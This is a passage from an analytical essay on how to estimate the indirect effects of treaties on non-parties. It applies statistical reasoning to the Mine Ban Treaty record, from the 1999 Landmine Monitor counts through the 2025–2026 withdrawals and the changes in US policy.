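All these comparisons use non-parties to estimate what parties would have done without the treaty. This doesn't work if the treaty also influenced the non-parties. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the field, Simmons (2010) accepts that studies that treat ratification as the cause may underestimate a treaty's wider effects, because states that never ratify can also adopt its norms.

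Suppose a treaty bans a practice, and we somehow know how many states in each group would engage in it in a given year, with and without the treaty. The numbers are invented.

| | Without the treaty | With the treaty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that become parties | 14% | 5% | 9 points |
| States that stay outside | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Gap between the groups | 6 points | 7 points | |

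Without the treaty, the future parties would already have behaved better by 6 points, which is the selection effect. The treaty improves their conduct by 9 points, which widens the gap to 15. It also improves the non-parties' conduct by 8, which narrows the gap again to 7. In general:

observed gap = effect on parties + selection effect − effect on non-parties

7 = 9 + 6 − 8

Let P₀ and P₁ be the parties' rates without and with the treaty, and N₀ and N₁ the non-parties' rates. Then the observed gap, N₁ − P₁, equals (P₀ − P₁) + (N₀ − P₀) − (N₀ − N₁) for any values of the four rates.

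A researcher who corrected perfectly for selection would subtract the 6 points and conclude that the treaty reduced the practice by 1 point, when it actually reduced it by 9 points among parties and 8 among non-parties. Her correction would make the estimate worse, because the selection effect was offsetting most of the error from the spillover. Comparing changes over time, a method called *difference-in-differences*, also gives 1 point, since the parties improved by 9 points and the non-parties by 8. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) proves in general that this method subtracts the spillover onto the comparison group, so a spillover in the same direction as the main effect pushes the estimate towards zero.

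The 1 point measures what joining adds once the treaty exists, provided the treaty would have influenced the future parties as strongly as it did the outsiders had they stayed out. In that case they would have ended up at 6%, and joining took them to 5%. *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States* (2025) makes the same distinction for gun laws, where the usual methods estimate the effect of one state's law while holding other states' laws fixed. Anyone valuing the whole treaty needs the 9 and the 8 instead.

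It would be a mistake, though, to treat every small gap as a sign of a large hidden effect. Researchers see only the 5% and the 12%, and very different histories lead to those two numbers:

| What happened | Parties without treaty | Non-parties without treaty | Effect on parties + selection − effect on non-parties | Average change across all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty restrained both groups | 14% | 20% | 9 + 6 − 8 | down 8.5 points |
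| The parties were already different | 6% | 12% | 1 + 6 − 0 | down 0.5 points |
| The practice leaked to non-parties | 8% | 8% | 3 + 0 − (−4) | up 0.5 points |
| The treaty provoked everyone | 4% | 4% | −1 + 0 − (−8) | up 4.5 points |

The averages assume equal numbers of parties and non-parties. The gap is 7 points in every row, although the treaty is very valuable in the first and harmful in the last. Researchers could make the mistake in the last row in practice. *What Do Randomized Studies of Housing Mobility Demonstrate?*, on experiments that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods, warns that when people in a study affect each other, a researcher could easily find a benefit in a treatment that harms everyone. So even assigning states to treaties by lottery would not solve the problem, because it would remove the selection effect but leave the effect on non-parties.

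Some statistical methods try to measure spillovers directly. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) defines the spillover on untreated units as the effect of exposure to others' treatment, averaged over how exposed they are. For a treaty, exposure might be the share of a state's allies or suppliers that have joined. Comparing more and less exposed states could work reasonably well for supply controls, because some non-parties depend on suppliers in party states and others don't. It seems much less promising for a worldwide norm, which reaches every government at about the same time and so leaves no unexposed states for comparison. The alternative is to forecast each group's conduct from its own past, but the forecast must correctly account for everything else that changed in the same years.

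Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) argues that governments often ratify human rights treaties as window dressing, while the growing worldwide legitimacy of human rights improves what governments actually do. If that is right, comparing parties with non-parties would mostly pick up the window dressing and miss improvements that both groups share. But a treaty's supporters could explain away any disappointing result by saying that the treaty improved non-parties too, so that claim needs its own evidence.

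### What the history of particular cases can add

The missing numbers are N₀ and P₀, what each group would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two crude substitutes, conduct at signing and the trend in the years before it. Archives sometimes hold better evidence. If a non-party's army had a funded plan to buy a weapon and the government cancelled it, the plan is fairly direct evidence of N₀, and the papers from the cancellation may give the reason. Such papers are usually secret, so researchers have to rely on outward signs. Four are worth looking for, though each can mislead.

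**Restraint in war.** A state gives up little by not using a weapon in peacetime, so its restraint may reflect indifference rather than a norm. Indifference is a poor explanation when a losing army leaves an effective weapon in its depots, but it is hard to know whether the weapon really would have helped. America's very limited use of mines after 2001, for example, is good evidence of a norm only to the extent that its commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq would have gained from laying more. Fear of retaliation in kind, or an ally's threat to cut off supplies, can produce the same restraint. The ally may be making its threat because of the treaty, but fear of retaliation would deter an army with or without a treaty.

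When a government hides or denies a practice instead of defending it openly, that can be a sign of stigma. But armies hide most things, and a government may hide a practice without cutting it back. Japan remained a party to the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, while breaking it systematically and often in secret. Its cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of the violations.

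**A policy reversed when the norm weakens.** If a norm was holding a government back, the government should change its policy when other states start to abandon the norm. If it never wanted the weapon, its policy should stay the same. But norms against weapons tend to weaken when wars break out, and war also makes the weapons more useful, so a state that rearms then might have done so with the norm intact. The best evidence would come from states far from the fighting, whose need for the weapon hasn't changed. A state that doesn't reverse its policy may never have cared about the norm, or may have absorbed it so thoroughly that other states' conduct no longer matters.

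**Timing.** A treaty can't have caused what happened before anyone expected it. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol that restricts them. They take this as a sign that the protocol required little. But firms and governments may have acted early because they expected the rules. Von Stein disagreed with Simmons and Hopkins about this kind of anticipation. Von Stein's best evidence against it is that states complied better in the year they accepted Article VIII than in later years. A government trying to build a lasting reputation would be unlikely to relapse so soon.

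The date to use is therefore when the treaty became likely, which may be years before ratification. A change after a treaty can also mislead, because states often conclude treaties when a rivalry is ending and they would have cut back anyway.

How much any of these signs should change someone's mind depends on how much more common it is when a treaty works than when it doesn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a treaty restrained some non-party, and that an army forgoes a useful weapon in 60% of cases where a treaty has restrained it and 20% where it hasn't. The sign is three times as likely if the treaty worked, so seeing it should raise the reader's odds from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. Concealment might appear in 80% of cases where the treaty worked and 60% where it didn't, since secrecy is so common. Seeing it would raise the reader's estimate only from 25% to about 31%. These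 percentages are guesses, and the effects of two signs can't simply be multiplied together if one cause, such as pressure from a powerful ally, could have produced both.

The choice of cases can also bias the result for or against treaties, if a researcher studies only famous examples of restraint or only scandals. Simmons and Hopkins's advice to study matched pairs helps with this for parties, because the matching determines which cases are studied. A comparable approach for non-parties would be to list in advance every one that owned the weapon and fought a war, then count how many used it, including those whose restraint or use attracted no attention at the time.

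## Landmines: what non-parties did after the ban

Something close to that list exists for landmines. Since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that pressed for the Mine Ban Treaty, has published an annual report recording, country by country, who used, made, sold or stored anti-personnel mines. The campaigners would like to show that their treaty works, but they also want to catch offenders, and they name governments that deny laying mines as well as those that admit it. Bower's argument that the treaty puts pressure on parties and non-parties alike has to be consistent with this record.

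### Users, exporters and producers

The counts below come from Landmine Monitor (2009), which reviewed the first decade of reports, and from Landmine Monitor (2010) and Landmine Monitor (2021).

| Year of report | Governments that probably used mines | Countries where armed groups used them |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 | 13 |
| 2001 | 13 | 19 |
| 2002 | 14 | 14 |
| 2003 | 9 | 11 |
| 2004 | 4 | 16 |
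| 2007 | 2 | 8 |
| 2010 | 1 | 6 |
| 2021 | 1 | at least 6 |

The government column covers all states, but nearly every government in it was outside the treaty at the time. By 2009 the campaigners had not confirmed any mine use by a party, though they had found credible allegations that Ugandan and Zimbabwean troops laid mines in Congo around 2000. Both governments denied this. After 2004, the only governments that Landmine Monitor counted as using mines in its first decade were those of Georgia, Myanmar, Nepal and Russia, all non-parties.

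Part of this clean record comes from when states joined. Angola signed in 1997, admitted laying mines until 2002, and had ratified by late 2004. Ethiopia signed, fought a border war with Eritrea from 1998 to 2000 in which mines were widespread, and ratified in December 2004. Both governments became parties after the fighting stopped, which is consistent with a selection effect.

The starting figure is also uncertain. Landmine Monitor (1999) named only eight governments as likely users and listed others under unconfirmed allegations, so the number of users may really have fallen from about eight to one.

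Counting the governments that used mines also ignores how many each one laid. Georgia, which used them occasionally and denied it, counts as much as India. Apart from Ethiopia and Eritrea, the heaviest users in the decade after the treaty were Russia, in Chechnya in 1999 and 2000, and India and Pakistan, during their military standoff from December 2001 to mid-2002. Large non-party armies therefore still laid mines on a large scale after the ban when they had a pressing use for them.

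The trade in mines seems to have collapsed around 1995, two years before the treaty, since military specialists cited in Landmine Monitor's 1999 report knew of no major shipments in about the previous four years. Landmine Monitor identified 34 states that had exported mines. By early 1999, 22 of them had signed the treaty. Of the other 12, all but Iraq said they no longer exported mines, or at least not the older types. Up to 2021, the campaigners who publish Landmine Monitor had never conclusively documented a transfer from one state to another.

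Some states may still have transferred mines in secret. Iran claims it stopped exporting mines in 1997, but mine clearers in Afghanistan found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. UN investigators reported that Ethiopia and Eritrea, both parties to the ban by then, supplied mines to forces in Somalia in 2006. Both countries denied it.

More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines at some time. In 2021, Landmine Monitor still listed 12 as producers, all non-parties, but identified only India, Iran, Myanmar, Pakistan and Russia as likely to be making any. The other seven were mostly idle but had not ruled out starting again.

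The list of non-party producers has hardly changed, though. In 1999 it had 16 states, none of them signatories. Four have since come off it permanently. Three of those (Iraq, Turkey and Yugoslavia, through its successor Serbia) joined the treaty, and the fourth, Egypt, says it stopped production in 1988. So among states that stayed outside the treaty, factories stopped producing mines, but almost no government gave up the right to resume production.

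Singapore may be an example of the market pressure described earlier. Norway's petroleum fund sold its shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because the company made mines. A New Zealand fund did the same in 2006, and the largest Dutch pension fund announced in 2007 that it had stopped investing in the company. In 2015 the company said it had left the mine business. All three investors came from party states, but their pressure may not explain the exit, because it came thirteen years after the first sale and the company may have had few customers left to lose.

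Stockpile estimates, which cover only non-parties, are the most misleading of these figures. They fell from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million in 2021, but nearly all of that drop comes from one revision. In 2014 China told the campaigners that it had fewer than 5 million mines, when they had assumed 110 million. By 2008 China had reported destroying only a little over 2 million, so most of the mines in the old estimate may never have existed. China may also count a container of scatterable mines as a single mine, which would make its own figure too low.

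### The United States

American forces last used anti-personnel mines on any scale in 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait. Landmine Monitor's *United States* records one use since then, of a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002, which the government acknowledged only in 2014. The United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992 and has made none since 1997.

US policy on the treaty swung back and forth over the same period. In 1998 the Clinton administration said that it would sign in 2006 if it could develop alternatives by then. In 2004 the Bush administration dropped that goal, but promised that by the end of 2010 it would stop using *persistent* mines, which stay live until someone sets them off or removes them. The military kept the promise. Landmine Monitor's *United States* quotes the military's statement that it moved all its persistent mines to inactive stocks.

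In 2014 the Obama administration ruled out making or buying any more anti-personnel mines and limited their use to Korea. Landmine Monitor's *United States* quotes the administration's explanation that "unique circumstances" there prevented a complete ban. In January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled this policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) let senior commanders use mines anywhere in the world if the mines destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that disables them. In June 2022 the Biden administration restored the limit to Korea, according to FCNL (2022), a Quaker lobbying group. But in late 2024 the administration sent mines to Ukraine.

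The treaty came too late to have caused the last large-scale US use of landmines in 1991 or the US export moratorium of 1992. The moratorium is better seen as one of the treaty's causes, since Landmine Monitor counts it among the first significant steps towards a ban. France and others soon followed, and in December 1993 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same. The campaign to ban landmines also began in 1992 and may deserve some credit for that early restraint. The treaty's role in the US production halt is less clear, because the halt came in the year governments negotiated the treaty.

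The treaty could explain why the United States didn't resume producing anti-personnel mines. The best evidence is two weapons that it planned and then cancelled or changed. It cancelled RADAM in fiscal year 2002. Spider had a feature that would have let a victim set it off, and it would have been the first American anti-personnel mine since 1997. In 2008 the army decided to buy Spider only in a version that a soldier has to detonate. This removed the feature that the treaty prohibits, though the army may have had other reasons for the change.

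The record of use is less informative. American forces laid one mine in three decades, while US policy ranged from promising to join the treaty to allowing mines everywhere. But their commanders may have had little need for more.

### China, India and Russia

In the late 1990s, all three governments endorsed the eventual elimination of mines or said they might join the treaty. China became the most supportive of the three. It has voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty since 2005, and Landmine Monitor (2021) lists it among 11 non-signatories that did so in the latest vote. India, Russia and the United States abstained. In 2008, sources in Beijing said that China's mine factories were idle, closed or making other things. But China fought no war in these years, so it gave up little by laying no mines.

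India sent an observer to every meeting of the parties from 2004 to 2009, and it has a formal moratorium on exports. It confirmed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it made mines in 2007 and 2008, and its stock was estimated at 4–5 million mines in both 1999 and 2021. India laid large numbers of mines when it expected a war with Pakistan, and the campaigners have not listed it as a user since that crisis passed.

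Russia's record is more mixed. Its officials confirmed in 2006 that its forces were still using mines in Chechnya, and 2010 was the first year Landmine Monitor did not list it as a user. Yet Russia said it had destroyed 19.5 million mines between 2000 and 2004. In 2020 it told the UN that it shared the treaty's goals but regarded mines as an effective way to secure its borders. It displayed new rocket-delivered mines at exercises in 2021, the year before it invaded Ukraine.

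Some of these states' actions were compliance with another treaty. China, India, Russia and the United States are parties to the landmine protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines that are hard to detect or that stay live. Russia and China destroyed large numbers of mines that broke those rules or had expired. Crediting this destruction to pressure from the Mine Ban Treaty would mistake a legal obligation for an indirect effect of the ban.

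### Wars, substitutes, military value and surplus

Mine use may have fallen because wars in which armies want mines became rarer. The 1999 report rejected this explanation, but it appeared only about sixteen months after the signing ceremony. The number of users fell sharply later, between the 2002 and 2004 reports, and by then Angola's war and the standoff between India and Pakistan had ended.

The armed groups' column suggests that demand for mines did not disappear. In 2021 armed groups were laying improvised mines in Afghanistan, Colombia, India, Myanmar, Nigeria and Pakistan, but Myanmar was the only one of these countries where the campaigners confirmed that the government was also laying mines. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a government fighting insurgents often has less use for mines than they do. Its own patrols have to use the roads. Myanmar's army is an exception,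 and its officials say it lays mines around bridges, pylons and small outposts.

Wars between states are a better test, and there are two. In August 2008 Georgia and Russia, both non-parties that had used mines in recent years, fought over South Ossetia. Both used cluster munitions. Each accused the other of laying mines, but Human Rights Watch investigated several times and found no evidence that either had. That looks like restraint, and the accusations suggest that both governments thought mine use was shameful. But the war moved quickly and lasted only days, so the armies had little time to benefit from minefields.

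The other was in 2020 between Armenia and Azerbaijan, also non-parties. Landmine Monitor found signs of new mines but couldn't confirm who had laid them. Armenia denied using mines in the war. In 2021 its acting prime minister said that soldiers had mined parts of the border, and Armenia handed over maps of about 97,000 mines, some or all of which may have been older. The 2021 count of one user government may therefore be too low.

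Some of the decline happened because armies replaced mines with other weapons. The treaty allows devices that a soldier sets off by hand, which can guard a position much as a mine does. American troops used such devices in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. But where an army adopted them because of the treaty's definition of a mine, as may have happened with Spider, the switch is an effect of the treaty, and it makes the land safer for civilians afterward.

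If mines had little military value, governments gave up little by abandoning them, but soldiers who wanted to keep mines thought they were valuable. The Department of Defense called them a "force multiplier" in a 2020 memo, and Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy* reports that a Pentagon spokesman still described them as vital in April 2021. The department had reason to praise a weapon it was defending, and American forces had managed almost entirely without mines since 1991. But the memo's main argument is about enemies who may outnumber American forces, and the United States didn't fight such an enemy in those years. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in the war for which it keeps the mines.

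Finally, an oversupply of mines could explain why factories stopped making them, even without a norm. In 1999 the campaigners estimated that governments held more than 250 million mines. The UN and the American government had estimated in the mid-1990s that armies and rebels were laying about 2.5 million a year. At that rate, the stockpiles would have lasted about a hundred years.

Suppliers appear to have held back from selling mines, though this began before the treaty. By 2009 very few armed groups had access to factory-made mines, and many made their own. A surplus of mines doesn't explain this, since governments with too many have an incentive to sell them cheaply.

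### Armed groups and a statistical test

Only states can join the treaty. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 1998, invites rebel movements to sign a *deed of commitment* instead, which bans mines and lets Geneva Call check that they comply. By 2021 at least 70 armed groups had promised to stop using mines, through this deed or in other ways.

Some who renounced mines later used them. In October 1998 the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, declared mines un-Islamic, banned them and endorsed the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*. In 2001, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines in Afghanistan* found no credible evidence that they had used any since, apart from some recent allegations. They became an insurgency after losing power, and in 2020 the UN attributed the country's pressure-plate mines almost exclusively to them.

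Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (2018), tested the effects of both the treaty and the deed. They paired each government with the armed groups it had fought, in about 20 countries where Geneva Call worked, and followed each pair up to 2009. They first compared signers with non-signers. Then, much as von Stein did for the IMF, they jointly modelled whether the government joined the treaty, whether the group signed the deed, and whether one of the two later used mines.

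Their estimates are easier to read as probabilities. Take a government or group that would otherwise have a 50% chance of using mines in a given year. Converted in this way, their results are:

| | Simple comparison | Allowing for the decision to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Government that has joined the treaty | 26% | 29% (roughly 8–62%) |
| Armed group that has signed the deed | 52% | 15% (roughly 3–46%) |

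Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that the treaty had no notable effect on governments, because states that were not using mines were especially likely to join. That may be right, but their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The estimated effect on governments barely changed, while its margin of error nearly doubled and now includes no effect. The estimated influence of hidden factors linking a government's decision to join with its use of mines was also close to zero, so these factors do not explain why the result became insignificant.

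For armed groups, the correction matters a great deal. Geneva Call seeks out groups that use mines, so those that signed its deed would probably have used more mines than the others, and a simple comparison hides their improvement. The researchers suggest that groups improve because they value the rare recognition that comes with signing, or because monitoring makes them more vulnerable. The deed's estimated effect ranges from very large to slight, and the sample is small. The data also count remote-controlled bombs as mines, though neither the treaty nor the deed was mainly about such bombs.

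When a government had joined the treaty, its opponents were more likely to use mines, which may mean that one side's restraint gave the other an advantage. The more countries had ratified the treaty, the less likely governments were to use mines, whether or not they had joined. Ten more ratifications would lower a 50% chance of use to about 35%. An indirect effect of the treaty could explain this pattern, but so could anything else that changed steadily over the decade, because the number of ratifications rose every year.

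### How large the effect could have been

According to Landmine Monitor (2022), most of the 33 non-parties abide by the treaty's key provisions. Most of them probably weren't laying mines in 1998 either, and as many as 30 may still stockpile mines, which the treaty forbids.

Mine use is the better measure. The 1999 report named five of about 50 non-signatories (10%) as likely users: Israel, Myanmar, Sri Lanka, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Including Congo and Eritrea, which faced only allegations, raises the share to 14%. In 2021, one of 33 non-parties (3%) was a confirmed user. If non-parties would otherwise have kept using mines at the 1999 rate, the treaty and its campaign together stopped 7% to 11% of them, or two to four governments a year. This is a plausible upper bound.

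The true figure is probably much lower, mainly because five of those seven governments later joined the treaty. Their restraint counts as the conduct of parties and belongs in the formal chain. Of the two that stayed outside, Myanmar never stopped laying mines, and Israel had been laying them in southern Lebanon, which it occupied until 2000.

Five other non-parties (Georgia, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Russia) started using mines after 1998 and later stopped without joining the treaty. India and Pakistan stopped when their standoff ended, and Nepal stopped when its civil war did. Russia's use in Chechnya declined as the fighting there did. Only Georgia fought another war soon afterward without using mines, in 2008. One seems a more reasonable guess than four for the number of non-party governments the treaty kept from using mines each year, and the record doesn't rule out zero. Even one may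 be too high, because it includes whatever the campaign against mines would have achieved without the treaty.

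## Whether a norm holds when states feel threatened

The guess that the mine ban keeps about one government outside the treaty from using mines each year is based mostly on years when few governments badly wanted to use them. If condemnation hurts a government about as much in every war, it prevents only the least useful uses of a weapon.

Counting the governments that use a weapon in an average year can make a norm against it look more effective than it is. Suppose minor conflicts account for 10% of the harm the weapon does and major wars for the other 90%. A norm that halves use in minor conflicts and changes nothing in major wars prevents 5% of the harm, but the count might still fall by nearly half.

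### Mines in the war in Ukraine

Russia, a non-party, has laid huge numbers of mines since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), describes Russian use as extensive since 2014 and says that mass use since 2022 has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine has an interest in saying this, but the campaigners who publish Landmine Monitor also list Russia in 2026 as a user, and as a state that appears to be actively making or developing mines. Any restraint Russia showed after the fighting in Chechnya ended once its army had a long front to hold.

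Ukraine is a party to the treaty, and it has broken the rules too. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Ukraine is still investigating whether its forces used mines around Izium in 2022. In November and December 2024, Ukraine received antipersonnel mines that it had requested from the United States. Human Rights Watch also sees growing signs that Ukraine is laying mines and making its own, including some for drones to place, though the scale is unclear. According to FCNL, the American transfer violated the Biden administration's 2022 policy, and Ukraine violated the treaty by accepting the mines. In the formal chain, compliance is up to the parties, but here a non-party, the United States, made it easier for a party to violate the treaty.

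Ukraine then announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw from the treaty, as The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reported. The treaty doesn't let a country at war leave, and in July Ukraine declared a suspension instead. It argues that it can suspend certain obligations while fighting an international armed conflict, according to UN News (2025). Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls this unlawful, and Canada and the UN also reject it. The objection is a good one, because parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, and a promise they could suspend in wartime would apply only when they had little use for mines.

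The number of non-parties laying mines has also risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on Landmine Monitor 2026, lists the governments of Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Ukraine as recent users. All but Ukraine are non-parties.

| Year of report | Non-parties | Non-parties named as users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | about 50 | 5 | 10% |
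| 2021 | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| 2026 | 35 | 4 | 11% |

The share of non-parties using mines is back to its 1999 level. If it would have stayed at 10% without the treaty, the treaty no longer has an indirect effect on use. But the numbers are tiny, and this conclusion may be too pessimistic for two reasons. Governments may now be fighting more wars in which they want mines than in 1999, so the share without a treaty might be well above 10%. And because North Korea and Iran are closed countries, their armies may have laid mines for years before anyone documented it.

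Casualty figures are a worse guide to whether the norm holds. Landmine Monitor counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That is fair for Myanmar, where both sides are laying mines and 1,891 people were killed or injured. But the count covers all types of mine, unexploded cluster munitions and other explosives left over from war, many of them years old.

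Syria had 1,602 casualties, more than 50% above its 2024 figure, largely because civilians returned to contaminated land after the Assad government fell. The worldwide total rose by 10%, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from MAG, a British mine-clearance charity. That is about 630 more people, at least 530 of them in Syria. The counts also depend heavily on how much information has come in. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed only 745 casualties in Myanmar.

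### Five states leave

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. They were the first states to withdraw. With three recent accessions (Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga), the treaty now has 162 parties.

Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation cited in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), says that, of the states that left, Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from Polish producers and Finland plans to make one million from 2028. The total is about a third of the mines that all non-parties were thought to hold in 2021. The organisation's secretary general, Raymond Johansen, argues that antipersonnel mines have very limited value in modern war. The five governments planning to fight with them evidently disagree.

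All five states that left are on or near Russia's border, and no distant state has followed them. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, later than any other EU member, so their attachment to the ban may never have been strong. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, but its border is short and remote, and it hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty. Lebanon joined during an armed conflict, which is hard to explain if governments accept the ban only when they feel safe.

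### The American memo

On 2 December 2025, while the treaty's parties were meeting in Geneva, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo at what the administration now calls the Department of War (2025). He rescinded the department's rules for the Biden administration's Korea-only policy, which the president had already cancelled. He also ordered a review that would recommend a new policy within 90 days. Hegseth specified much of the result in advance:

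- The new policy would set no geographic limits on planning for or using mines.
- Combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in each region, would have the authority to use them.
- The military would destroy only the mines in its stocks that no longer worked or were unsafe.

An interim policy took effect at once. Commanders may authorise mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and tell the secretary afterwards. The ban on persistent mines remains, and the self-destruction rules match those of the 2020 policy. Hegseth also gives similar reasons, stressing that mines save soldiers and ammunition.

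The administration didn't announce the change. The Washington Post obtained the memo, and the Daily Herald carried the Post's report under the title *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. In *Reversal of U.S. Landmine Ban Endangers Civilians and Undermines Human Rights Globally* (2025), Amnesty International USA's advocacy director called the change a major setback for civilians in conflict zones.

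The review was due by 2 March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch was still asking, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), what American policy was and whether it had changed. The interim rules have no expiry date, so they apply until Hegseth signs something else.

By the time of the letter, American forces seemed to have used mines in a war. In March 2026, photographs showed American anti-tank mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post analysis, called this apparently the first American use of landmines in more than two decades. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* adds that Iranian state television reported several deaths and that CBS couldn't verify the images.

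The Mine Ban Treaty covers only antipersonnel mines, and the photographs show none. The aircraft-dropped system, called Gator, normally releases 72 anti-tank and 22 antipersonnel mines together. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026), nobody had reported the antipersonnel type in Iran, and the military may have removed it to protect civilians. A dozen mines picked at random from a standard load would have only about a 4% chance of including no antipersonnel mines. Photographs are not a random sample, though, so their absence is at most a hint that someone took them out.

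### Two readings of the record

On a pessimistic reading, the norm held only where mines mattered little. Russia ignored it in a major war, and Ukraine broke its promise when it was short of soldiers and ammunition. Five states with reason to fear invasion left the treaty as soon as that fear became serious, and the United States kept the option of using mines in the same kind of war.

A more hopeful reading is that governments still act as if mines require justification. The five states gave notice of withdrawal and waited six months when they could have secretly violated the treaty. Ukraine invented a legal argument for its conduct. Hegseth kept the promise not to use persistent mines and wrote repeatedly about limiting harm to civilians.

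The pessimistic reading seems more accurate about whether armies lay mines, because most of the hopeful signs have other explanations. A government can leave a treaty lawfully out of respect for treaties in general, without thinking mines are wrong. Canada and the UN objected, but neither needs the weapon. Hegseth justified his limits on mines by citing the landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which binds the United States, and did not mention the Mine Ban Treaty. The norm may have had more influence on which mines states use. Self-destructing mines cost more than simple ones, and a government indifferent to criticism would have less reason to pay for them.

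Better evidence could separate the two readings:

| What to look for | If the norm held only where mines mattered little | If the norm still restrains states |
|---|---|---|
| Parties far from any threat | They stay, but resist new obligations that cost them anything | They stay and penalise those that leave |
| The mines that Poland and Finland buy | Whatever is cheapest and most effective | Types that switch themselves off, even at a higher price |
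| American antipersonnel mines in Iran | Commanders left them in, or removed them for purely tactical reasons | Commanders wanted them, and officials removed them because of the likely condemnation |
| After the war in Ukraine | Leavers keep their new mines while the threat lasts, and perhaps longer | Leavers rejoin or destroy their mines before the threat has completely gone |

Records of commanders' requests would be the most useful of these, because a refused request shows that the military wanted the weapon and that something stopped it. Governments rarely release such records during a war.

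### What one exit does to other states

When a state withdraws from a treaty, the treaty loses that state's compliance, which counts in the formal chain. The withdrawal can also change what other states do, which is a negative indirect effect. Other parties may follow the state out or trust it less. Non-parties can answer criticism by pointing out that the treaty's own members have decided they need the weapon.

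Schmidt measured the loss of trust in *Damaged Relations*. He collected every multilateral treaty registered with the United Nations from 1945 to 2010, a total of 2,579 treaties with 74,255 ratifications. He found only 572 cases in which a state left on its own while other members stayed. He studied the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty. Later exits would have made the comparison less clear, because earlier research had found that one exit makes others more likely, and states may expect them.

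For each exit, Schmidt tracked how often the treaty's other members and the states that had never joined it ratified agreements that included the leaver, before and after the exit. He compared the two groups using the difference-in-differences method described earlier.

In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it than they otherwise would have. Non-members showed no similar change. Prominent exits had larger effects, and exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on unrelated subjects. Schmidt's case study is France's 1966 withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. The other members knew it was coming but were still angry and tried to punish France.

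The method uses non-members as the comparison, so it would miss any damage to the leaver's reputation among all states, although Schmidt reports no sign of such damage. A change in politics could also cause both the exit and the loss of cooperation. Schmidt points out that cooperation should then start to fall before the state announces that it is leaving.

A penalty for leaving discourages exits, which helps the treaty last, but the lost agreements on other subjects are a loss that would not occur if there had been no treaty to leave. The lack of reaction from non-members also suggests that the penalty comes from a damaged relationship and not from worldwide disapproval. If so, a state that never joins would escape the penalty completely, and stigma would be an unreliable way to influence non-parties.

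Schmidt's study doesn't measure how much an exit weakens a norm, and the risk that other states follow may matter more. In an invented example, a treaty has ten parties, each with a 10% chance of leaving for its own reasons, so on average one leaves. If each remaining party has a further 10% chance of following once any party has left, the average rises to about 1.55.

Shared fear of Russia explains the mine ban withdrawals better than the idea that one state's exit prompted the next. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it intended to leave too. Acting together may still have made leaving easier, because each state faces less condemnation when five allies share it.

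### Cluster munitions

Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not among the roughly 110 parties to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have used these weapons heavily since 2022. The United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023, about 16 months before it sent antipersonnel mines.

That gap allows a rough comparison, since the supplier, the recipient and the war were the same. Ukraine had promised to give up mines but not cluster munitions, and American policy at the time prohibited sending mines. Both the promise and the policy resulted partly from the mine ban, so the treaty may have delayed the transfer. Need might also explain the delay, because Ukraine was running out of artillery shells in mid-2023 and cluster shells were an immediate substitute.

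If the mine ban was responsible for those 16 months, that was partly because Ukraine was a party, and that part of the effect belongs in the formal chain. Only the effect on American policy would be indirect.

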